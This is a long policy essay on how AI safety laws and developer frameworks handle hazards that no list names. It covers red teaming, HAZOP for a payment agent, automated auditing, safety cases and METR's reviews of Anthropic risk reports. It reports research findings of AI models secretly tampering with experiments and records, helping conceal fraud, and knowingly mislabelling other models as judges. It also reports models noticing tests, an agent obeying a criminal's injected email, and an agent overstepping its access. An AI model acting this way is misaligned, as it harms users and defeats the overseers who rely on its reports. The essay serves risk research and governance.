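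The manipulation case involves almost four times as many deaths as the state laws' threshold, but they are not caused in any of the three ways the laws cover. People direct the campaign, and the model follows their instructions. Even if the model had acted alone, the case would not be covered, because inciting a riot is not on the laws' list of crimes.

In the interaction case, two AI models are each safe alone but cause harm together, like two chemicals that are safe until they mix. The state laws do not cover this risk because neither model commits a crime or evades control. Their exclusion for harm in combination with other software would not apply, since both models contribute materially. A developer could identify the risk through the EU Code's structured process. But the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to developers of models rather than of AI systems, so each developer might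 regard the problem as its customers' responsibility, although the chapter also has a principle on assessing risks in context.

None of the four events alone would be large enough to meet the severity criterion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The laws set a much lower threshold of harm, and those in the American states also cover a narrower set of routes to that harm.

The test does not show how common the gaps are. Two of the four events were designed to fall outside the three routes, and most of the catastrophic risks that experts discuss may well fall inside them.

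### Legal certainty and coverage

The best argument for a closed list is that it tells companies what the law requires before an attorney general seeks a penalty. It also lets a small agency with little technical expertise concentrate on a few serious dangers, and it limits how officials can use their powers. Anthropic's proposal would forbid treating a developer worse for reasons unrelated to its model's capabilities or evaluation record. That rule would be harder to enforce if an agency could declare anything a catastrophic risk.

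California's list provides less certainty than its length suggests, because a developer still has to decide what counts as "expert-level assistance", how much supervision is "meaningful" and when a model has "evaded" control. These terms are much less exact than the list of chemicals and weights in the Concept Sciences case, where the prosecution failed over an ambiguity in the list.

The case for wider coverage is also stronger when the duties are light. SB 53 penalises developers for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements or not following their own frameworks, but not simply because a catastrophe occurs. If California dropped the three routes and kept the harm threshold, developers would mainly have to analyse and disclose more. Their lawyers might respond by writing vaguer frameworks that are easier to comply with. The added burden would still be much smaller than full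 PSM compliance would have been for a small chemical company.

The duties in the state laws add to those under other laws, so a victim of an unlisted hazard might still sue. But none of the state laws includes an equivalent of the general duty clauses in chemical safety law.

European developers face more uncertainty and much larger fines. The Code reduces the uncertainty by naming four risks that developers must always assess, and discussions with the AI Office let companies try to settle disagreements before a penalty. The Office can also check whether a company completed each step of its search for risks, which is easier than proving that it missed one. But a company could complete every step without searching thoroughly.

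The EU's combination seems better suited to a technology that changes within months, as long as the AI Office has enough experts to challenge a poor search for risks. The American states could get some of the same benefit without giving up their lists. California could add the three routes to its annual review, or require developers to report any risk above the harm threshold while keeping the stricter duties for listed routes. Legislatures can act quickly when they agree, as New York did when it replaced its original definition about three months after enacting it.

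## Searching for hazards that no list names

The EU Code requires developers to look for risks beyond the four it specifies, so they need some way of searching. Several methods exist, but most developers have promised to do very little searching.

### What developers promise

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a comparison of these promises, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

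Scores for each criterion range from 0% to 100%. A framework that never mentions a practice gets 0%, one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%, and one that describes a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores.

The median overall score was 18%, with Cohere lowest at 8% and Anthropic highest at 34%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. Nine of the 12 companies monitored two to four risk domains, and most did not explain why they left others out. Nine companies scored 0% for identifying unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". In its 2023 framework,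 OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for finding new risk categories, but its 2025 framework contained no such promise.

The near-zero scores are good evidence that companies had not committed to an open-ended search, but not that none of them was searching, because the scores measure written commitments rather than practice. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it, because its framework did not commit the company to continuing it. The scoring also did not distinguish a well-designed process from a poor one described in detail. Meta and Cohere scored 50% on a separate criterion for searching for new risks after release. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Some of the frameworks have changed since the study, including Anthropic's, which was assessed in its May 2025 version.

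### Open-ended red teaming

In ordinary red teaming, testers try to make a model do something the developer already worries about, such as explaining how to culture a pathogen. In open-ended red teaming they look for kinds of danger that nobody has specified. A developer might organise it like this:

1. Recruit testers from many fields, such as fraud investigation, nursing and power engineering, since people notice dangers in work they know.
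2. Give them the model with the tools and permissions that customers will have, but no list of targets.
3. Ask them to record anything harmful or surprising, even if it seems minor.
4. Try to reproduce each finding.
5. Group the findings by type and pick out those that no existing category covers.

It is hard to know when to stop. Testers who find nothing new for a week may have found everything, or they may keep looking in the same places. Statisticians met this problem when estimating how many animal species a survey had missed. If testers run n sessions, and N₁ types of failure appear exactly once, the chance that the next session reveals a new type is roughly

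N₁ / n.

If 60 types of failure each appear once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new type is about 6%. A large number of types seen only once suggests that the testers have narrowly missed many others.

A developer who checks this estimate every day and stops on the first good result tends to stop too early, because some results are good by luck. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they identified 538 types of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10%.

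Somebody also has to decide whether each session contains a failure. Li and colleagues used a cheap, imperfect labeller for most of this work and accurate labels to correct its errors. This reduced the number of accurate labels they needed from 3,045 to 896, but required 8,943 sessions. If an accurate label takes an expert 20 minutes, the method saves about 716 hours of expert time but requires about 5,900 more sessions. Another way of combining the two kinds of label needed more sessions and more accurate labels than checking every session.

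A 10% bound is loose for a product with millions of users, and it measures how often new failures occur rather than how much harm they do. A search of 3,045 sessions would probably have missed a failure as rare as the break-ins by Anthropic's models. The method also requires the test tasks to resemble future use, or to differ from it in a known way, but attackers are unlikely to behave like ordinary users.

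### HAZOP for an agent that pays invoices

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), one of the methods that the PSM standard accepts for chemical plants, depends less on what testers happen to try. A team divides a process into parts, writes down what each part should do, and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to find ways it could go wrong. For each deviation, the team records causes, consequences and safeguards. A team that applies "no" to the flow of cooling water, for example, would consider the failure that led to the explosion at T2 Laboratories.

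Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its email and its bank account. The agent should pay each approved invoice once, into the supplier's usual account, and then tell the user. Three standard guidewords give:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent makes no payment and sends no report | It meets an error and stops | The user assumes the supplier has the money | An alert if no report arrives within an hour |
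| As well as | The agent pays the invoice and also changes the company's payroll records | It can reach the payroll app and thinks a correction would help | Staff receive the wrong pay | Access only to the apps that the task needs |
| Other than | The agent pays somebody other than the supplier | A criminal's email tells it to use new bank details | The company loses the money | A person confirms new bank details by telephone |

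*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes tests for all three kinds of failure. In these tests the agent can reach every app, and only the user's request determines which apps it should change. An agent that oversteps usually succeeds because nothing blocks it.

Each failure looks like an ordinary business loss. But if 500,000 companies use agents built on the same model, one well-written email might deceive all of those agents. At $2,000 per company, the loss would be $1 billion, the figure in California's law. The three rows would not have shown the team this, because a HAZOP usually examines one process at a time. The team would also have to ask how many agents could fail together.

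Some researchers have proposed guidewords for AI. Chambers (2025) suggests "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" in slides for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which do not necessarily reflect its policy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the method to the safety analysis. Decision-makers have 90 minutes to find objections that the analysis has not recorded, using guidewords such as "assumed" and "deferred" but no automated help.

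A more basic difficulty is that HAZOP needs a description of what the system should do, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods designed for bounded, predictable systems are hard to apply to such models. HAZOP therefore suits a product built on a model better than the model itself, although a model developer could still use it to analyse a few typical products.

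It is also slow. For an agent with 12 parts, checking four properties of each part against seven guidewords produces 336 questions, or 28 hours of meetings at five minutes a question. Synergenog reports a study in which experts judged only 19–37% of AI-written HAZOP scenarios to be valid, so a reviewer who handed the work to a language model would have to read roughly three to five scenarios to find a valid one.

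Software can at least prevent a language model from skipping questions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for a related method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for control actions that could be unsafe. The tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of error, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Five controllers with six actions each and four types of error would produce 120 slots. But the model also proposes the list of controllers, so if it omits one, the tool creates no slots for it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

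### Aspect-oriented hazard analysis

HAZOP starts from what a system should do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from what it has and what it could affect. Applied to the payment agent, their method would go roughly as follows:

1. **List the aspects.** There are four kinds: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (the agent's tools, access and surroundings) and impact domains (the people, institutions and ecosystems it could affect).
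2. **Treat each aspect as the bottleneck.** Assessors hold the others fixed and ask what harm would become possible if this one reached its highest plausible level. They might raise the agent's payment limit from $5,000 to the company's whole balance.
3. **Consider success and failure.** An agent can do harm by succeeding at something nobody wanted, such as talking a supplier into revealing another customer's prices. It can also fail at something people did want, such as reading a decimal point correctly.
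4. **Combine aspects.** Knowing how the company approves payments may be harmless, and so may having access to a manager's email. Together they could let the agent approve its own payments.

The last step quickly becomes too large to complete, since fifty aspects make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend checking the pairs but considering larger groups mainly through threats that people know about or can imagine.

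They choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This could correct a bias that Ziosi and colleagues found in company frameworks, which focus more on what models can do than on the models' tools and surroundings. But assessors still have to fill in the specific hazards themselves, and Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that a taxonomy can seem more complete than it is.

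### Automated exploration

Developers can also use AI models to search for bad behaviour in other models. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool for doing this, and has since handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An AI "auditor" then plays the users and simulates the tools in a long conversation with the model under test, and another AI model, the judge, scores the conversation. People read the most worrying transcripts. Anthropic says that testing a new idea takes only minutes of hands-on work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in an early case study, several models tried, unprompted, to disclose apparent wrongdoing by an organisation.

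Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to explore the behaviour of 14 models from six companies. They describe four kinds of failure in simulated workplaces:

- secretly altering an experiment that the model objected to;
- helping a user to conceal fraud;
- knowingly giving another model's behaviour the wrong label; and
- coaching a person to disclose confidential information.

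In the fraud scenario, one model tampered with company records in all 20 of its runs, while two others never did.

The mislabelling is a good example of open-ended discovery, because the researchers first noticed it while reading transcripts from other tests. It also casts doubt on automated searches, which rely on AI judges. In a follow-up experiment, Lynch and colleagues told judges that an accurate label would help train future models not to refuse certain requests on ethical grounds. Five Claude models then gave the wrong label 62–86% of the time. Stricter instructions reduced this to 7–23%, but several judges then often declined to answer. The researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models seem to care about, so error rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

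Judges can also raise false alarms, for example by marking down ambiguous answers. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 transcripts show a new hazard, and that a judge catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag eight real cases and about 200 false ones. At 15 minutes per transcript, a person would need about 52 hours to read them all. A second stage of testing can reduce this work. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method that proposes ways a change may have altered a model's behaviour and then checks whether each difference is real.

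With only 20 runs per model, the search could also miss rarer problems. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, partly because they refined some scenarios using particular models. This may have made those models look worse.

Automated tools still depend heavily on people's ideas about what to look for. SURF, described in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), needs a written description of a failure before it can search for examples. It can find many unexpected cases of a problem somebody has named, but it is less suited to finding new kinds of problems.

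Researchers can measure how well a search works by planting problems for it to find. *AuditBench* (2026) plants unusual behaviours in models and asks AI auditors to identify them. An auditor must describe the specific behaviour, so it gets no credit for reporting only that a model "is biased". A team that finds eight of ten planted problems will probably find most problems of a similar kind, but the result shows little about whether it would find hazards unlike any that the researchers thought to plant.

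### Models that recognise a test

A search can also fail because the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In the experiment-tampering scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so the rates were similar whether or not it voiced the suspicion. Twenty runs are too few to show whether suspicion changes its behavior, and a model could suspect a test without mentioning it.

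Researchers have tried to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic added a classifier to Petri that checks at each turn whether the auditor is acting like a real user, but the company does not yet know how much this reduces models' unspoken suspicion that they are being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor continue an existing session between a user and an agent, writing in the user's voice and revealing only what that user would have had reason to share. This should make the test harder to recognise, though a model may still notice small differences.

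### From a finding to a new category

Most frameworks say little about what the developer will do once a search finds a new hazard. Ten of the 12 companies in the SaferAI study scored no more than 10% for having a way to add new risks to their risk models. Meta scored 75% because it had committed to designing new tests for any new threat scenarios it identified. But its process began only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, which might be too late.

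The first task is to report the hazard to someone with the authority to act. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, describes how the petroleum industry does this. A risk is often treated as "unknown" until the company has formally documented it, even if an employee already knows about it. To make the risk "known", managers must either accept it explicitly or approve a plan to reduce it. Morton needed such a procedure, because what its researchers knew about the dye never reached the hazard analysis team.

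An AI developer could keep a similar register and send each serious finding to the body that reviews its capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. If the danger involved another company's product, that company would need to know too. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register also record the assumptions behind each entry, how the developer found the risk and what has changed since. An outsider could then see whether the developer had dropped a hazard and why.

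The developer should need less evidence to take a temporary precaution than to create a permanent category. Suppose the payment agent follows a criminal's instructions in three of 20 tests. The true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 36%, but that is enough reason to stop the agent from changing bank details while the team investigates. If it then fails 30 of 200 tests, the range narrows to 11–21%. Before creating a category, the team would also need to know whether the situation could arise in real use, whether the model misunderstood or knowingly did wrong, and how large the harm could become. Many findings will belong in an existing category or fall below the severity level.

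In the meantime, the developer could delay wider release of the model, remove the tool involved, or require a person to approve certain actions. It could also set a deadline so that the investigation does not stay open indefinitely.

Some hazards will appear only after release. *Chunky Post-Training* notes that developers typically discover the full range of a model's failures through the varied ways people use it. Post-release monitoring can find these hazards only if it looks beyond the named risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's framework mentioned observing how people used its models, but apparently only for risks it had already identified. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said its monitoring would draw on misuse incidents, further testing and updated threat models. The September version referred only to "post-market monitoring".

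A developer could also compare incident reports from other companies with its own register and ask whether its models might fail in the same way, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face breach. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that many public databases rely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract attention over the most common or most severe ones. A database also can't include a kind of accident that has never happened.

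### A margin for what the search missed

Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield. People crossing it should avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting them, and have some protection against the rest. The essay found that the frameworks of early 2025 mostly attempted only the first. The authors want developers to estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has anticipated, and to stop if it is too high. If K is the estimated risk from known hazards, U the allowance for unknown ones and T the most the developer will accept, the rule is

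K + U ≤ T.

Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe and estimates the known risk at 0.7%. If it allows 0.5% for unknown hazards (U), the total is 1.2%, and it must reduce the risk or stop even though the known hazards alone are within the limit. According to the paper, even a rough figure for U is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for a different response from a 0.2% chance.

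The three authors believe that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, but the case for a margin does not depend on that belief. Wisakanto and colleagues also ask for an "ample buffer" for unforeseeable risks, though Rogero co-wrote both works, so this support is not fully independent. The general idea is common in engineering. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists as one strategy building a system stronger than necessary so that it can survive unexpected events.

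One objection to an unlimited duty to search is that no inspector can confirm that a company has looked for everything, and after an accident almost any hazard will seem like one it should have found. Similarly, no test can show whether 0.2% or 5% is the right figure for U, so a company could choose whichever number lets it continue. A margin is easier to enforce in chemistry, where an inspector can check whether a material meets the 100 °C margin for stability.

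This objection is convincing against a duty to find every hazard, but much weaker against a duty to search in specified ways. An inspector can check whether a team answered every question in a HAZOP, how many planted problems it found, and whether it kept testing until it reached a preset limit. The company's own history also gives a rough check on U. If four of its last ten serious incidents came from hazards missing from its register, unknown hazards caused two-thirds as many incidents as known ones. The company would then have to explain an estimate of U that was only a tiny fraction of K. These smaller incidents are an imperfect guide to catastrophes, but they would at least tie the estimate to data an auditor can check.

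A developer can also build the margin into the product, by releasing it to a few users first or limiting what it can do without approval. Such limits make the product less useful even if no hidden hazard exists, but they work without anyone having to identify the hazard. If each of the 500,000 payment agents could spend only $500 a day without a person's approval, the most they could lose in a day would fall from $1 billion to $250 million, whether the cause was a criminal's email or something nobody had thought of.

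## Requiring developers to show that a model is safe

A regulator that cannot name every hazard in advance can require the company to show that the risk from its product is acceptable. This is a performance-based duty, and the company usually meets it with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case can in principle cover hazards that no list names, because a company cannot show that a product is safe while ignoring a serious danger. But somebody still has to notice the danger, and how well the duty works depends a lot on who judges the argument.

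### From Piper Alpha to AI models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Safety cases became much better known after the 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. On July 6, workers removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Flammable liquid leaked past the plate and exploded. The fire burst gas pipelines, and 167 people died.

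A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the visit too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. His 1990 report recommended that every offshore operator send the regulator a safety case, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. In it, the operator must identify its major hazards, explain how it controls them, and show that people could shelter from a fire and escape. The operator must also keep reducing the risk until any further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. An installation cannot operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

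Researchers began adapting safety cases to advanced AI in 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research priority, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their frameworks. Feakins and colleagues criticise most of this work for starting the safety case too late in a model's development. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights supply only part of the evidence. AI safety cases tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", where the safety case is a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company has already built.

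### A small safety case

Consider again the AI agent that pays a company's invoices. Suppose its developer wants to show that criminals could rarely steal money with forged invoices. A minimal safety case might contain:

- **Claim.** The agent will pay fewer than 1 in 1,000 forged invoices.
- **Evidence.** Testers sent it 3,000 forged invoices, and it paid none of them.
- **Argument.** If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no payments in 3,000 tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true rate is therefore probably lower.
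- **Assumptions.** The forgeries resemble those that criminals will use. The agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Nobody gives it wider permissions after the tests.

A reviewer can challenge every line of this. The claim may be too weak, because if 1 in 1,000 forgeries succeeds, a criminal who sent one to each of 500,000 companies would succeed about 500 times. The first assumption is also doubtful, since criminals can keep changing a forgery until it works.

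Now suppose suppliers also start using AI agents, which offer a small discount for immediate payment. The payment agent accepts every offer and empties the company's account, leaving nothing for wages. The invoices are all genuine and the money goes to the right suppliers, so every line of the safety case may still be true. The developer did not think of this hazard, so the safety case omits it, just as a list would. In the earlier rule K + U ≤ T, the 3,000 tests provide evidence about K, the known risk, but not about U, the allowance for unknown risks.

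A safety case has one advantage over a list here, because a developer arguing that the agent is safe overall, and not only against forgeries, has to claim that it has found the important hazards. A reviewer can then ask for evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such a claim. The seventh of the eight main claims in its argument about misaligned models is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Another claim is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, an analysis of the training process and the results of its alignment tests. It also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models are better at hiding their abilities than it believes.

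The assumptions a developer writes down can still be wrong. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier. The company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A developer therefore needs to keep checking its safety case after release.

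### Anthropic's "strong argument" standard

Anthropic's policy originally defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls, and more capable models needed higher levels. The company moved away from this approach in stages. In October 2024 it stopped specifying safeguards in detail and instead specified the results they should achieve. It also stopped relying on prespecified tests, which it said "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". Instead, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold.

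Version 3, published in February 2026, lists no required controls for future models. Instead, Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" about the risk. For models in high-stakes settings, the developer should argue that the models will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The policy mentions measures that such an argument will probably need, including code review and monitoring, but leaves the choice to the developer. Anthropic kept the controls it already had in place.

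Anthropic says it made the change partly because it found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", as it does not yet know which safeguards those models will need. An early version of its framework also set fixed figures for testing, such as using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic later replaced some of these figures because new research could make specific methods outdated.

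Another reason, GovAI explains, is that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive controls or even a pause. Anthropic also argues that a developer that stops while less careful rivals continue may lose its influence without making the world safer.

This last argument affects how far the new standard binds Anthropic. The "strong argument" is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, so its own commitment to meet it depends on what competitors do. Anthropic commits to meeting the standard if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and to matching their risk reduction if they all make strong arguments of their own. GovAI notes that Anthropic also dropped a commitment to write an affirmative case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

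Critics think the flexibility weakens the commitment too much. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the safety levels were meant to bind Anthropic, so that it would have to keep a difficult promise or admit to breaking it. He argues that a developer can always convince itself that its model is safe if the release matters enough. Of the companies that promise a good argument, he complains, "They decide what is a good argument." In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin similarly objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended the changes as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

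GovAI's reviewers disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not honour, and they valued the new risk reports. They still worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges in the policy that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

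There are convincing reasons not to set a rigid list of safeguards for models that nobody has built yet. Those reasons do much less to justify letting a developer judge its own argument that a model is safe, because an outside reviewer can also apply a flexible standard. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has partly filled that role by reviewing several of Anthropic's reports.

### What the reviewers found

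METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show how close it was to the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

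METR found several problems with this evidence:

- **The answers were too coarse.** The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.
- **Anthropic followed up selectively.** Five employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic messaged them to clarify. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.
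- **The wording may have influenced people.** The survey introduced itself as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- **The argument missed a route to harm.** It dealt with full automation. If AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research, progress could still accelerate dramatically.

The last problem is another example of an omission that can occur in an argument as well as a list. Even a perfect survey could have left out partial automation, though in this case a reviewer found the omission.

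METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had found limits to Opus 4.6's abilities and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. A regulator with the power to reject safety cases could reasonably have rejected this one anyway, since the next model might not have months of public use as evidence.

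Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed misalignment risk in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. An argument that depends on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, so this finding is more worrying than the low rating suggests.

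In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### What the reviewers could see and publish

The three reviews had different terms:

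| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026, automated research | The report, unpublished details of the survey and monitoring, and answers to questions | Could redact the review or veto it; made no redactions |
| October 2026, misalignment | Only the internal version of the report | Could redact the review or veto it; made no redactions |
| November 2026, automated research | The private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

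In October, the reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Wider access in November came with heavier redactions. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

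That concern is legitimate, since publishing research methods could speed up the progress that worries safety researchers. But when details are withheld, outsiders must take the conclusions largely on trust. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, shows how much the missing details can matter. The public version of Anthropic's August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling in the pace of progress is one part of the company's threshold for automated research. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure but gave readers little idea of how close the company was to its threshold.

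Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that publishing evidence matters more than issuing verdicts. She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to investigate the important questions directly, as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy useful safeguards, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and the public could tell whether the evaluators were competent. Her argument seriously challenges AI safety cases, because a neatly structured set of claims can make people seem to know more than they do.

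Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to act as a check on the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic despite these ties, but it has no authority to stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

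Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report omits so much that an outside researcher could not properly assess its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review in other cases, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so for the August report. The policy does set useful conditions for full reviews. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals who conduct the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they must judge whether the redactions are reasonable.

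### New Zealand's leaking buildings

In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code. The code required buildings to adequately resist moisture from outside, but did not prescribe how to build a wall. A builder could follow an officially approved design or propose an alternative, and a local council or private certifier decided whether the building complied.

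Many builders fixed plaster-style cladding directly to the timber frame, without a gap for water to drain. Fashionable designs had complicated roofs and narrow eaves that let more rain reach the walls. From the late 1990s, builders also commonly used untreated timber. Water got in through small cracks and could not get out, so the frames rotted. Owners often discovered the damage years after an inspector had approved the house.

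In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home. The estimate of the number of homes was very uncertain, ranging from 22,000 to 89,000.

An official inquiry led by Don Hunn in 2002 found failures throughout the industry, including by designers, builders, certifiers and the national building authority. The political scientist Peter May blamed a lack of accountability. The code let builders choose their methods, but the people checking the results often lacked the knowledge or incentive to challenge them. Private certifiers depended on builders for work, much as a commercial AI evaluator might depend on the companies it assesses.

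The flexible goal was only one cause of the failures in New Zealand. The official standards also came to allow untreated timber, so some builders followed a specific rule and still built houses that rotted. Vancouver had a similar wave of leaking apartment buildings in the same period under a more prescriptive code. The New Zealand case is stronger evidence against poor checking than against performance-based rules in general.

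Cary Coglianese argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that support for this kind of regulation still rests largely on theory, with little research into its results. A company free to choose its own methods can find a cheaper way to reach the goal, but it can also find a way to pass the test without reaching it. Such rules also need measurable results, as he and Lazer had pointed out earlier. Inspectors can measure damp in a wall, even if too late, but there is no result to measure before an AI catastrophe, so the reviewer of a safety case has to judge a prediction.

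### Evidence from industries with safety cases

The British offshore industry is probably the best evidence that such a duty can work. British waters have had no fire or explosion on the scale of Piper Alpha since the safety case regulations came into force in 1993. But disasters of that size are rare under any rules. If one would happen every 25 years on average without the regulations, the chance of seeing none in 33 years would still be about 27%.

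Oil and gas leaks are a better measure because they are frequent enough to show a trend, and reported leaks became much less common over the following decades. Safety cases probably contributed, although the industry's equipment and maintenance changed too. Besides reading the safety cases, the regulator sent inspectors to installations to check whether operators followed them.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how a safety case can fail. In 2006 this surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a hot air duct. Engineers had completed the aircraft's safety case only a few years before and had rated a fire in that area as improbable. The official review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that they had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully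 for decades.

METR also relied partly on a record of safe use when it judged Opus 4.6. The record was more relevant there, because somebody would probably have noticed if the model had been automating whole fields of research. Such a record would be much weaker evidence against a hazard that goes unnoticed until the right conditions arise, like the duct on the Nimrod.

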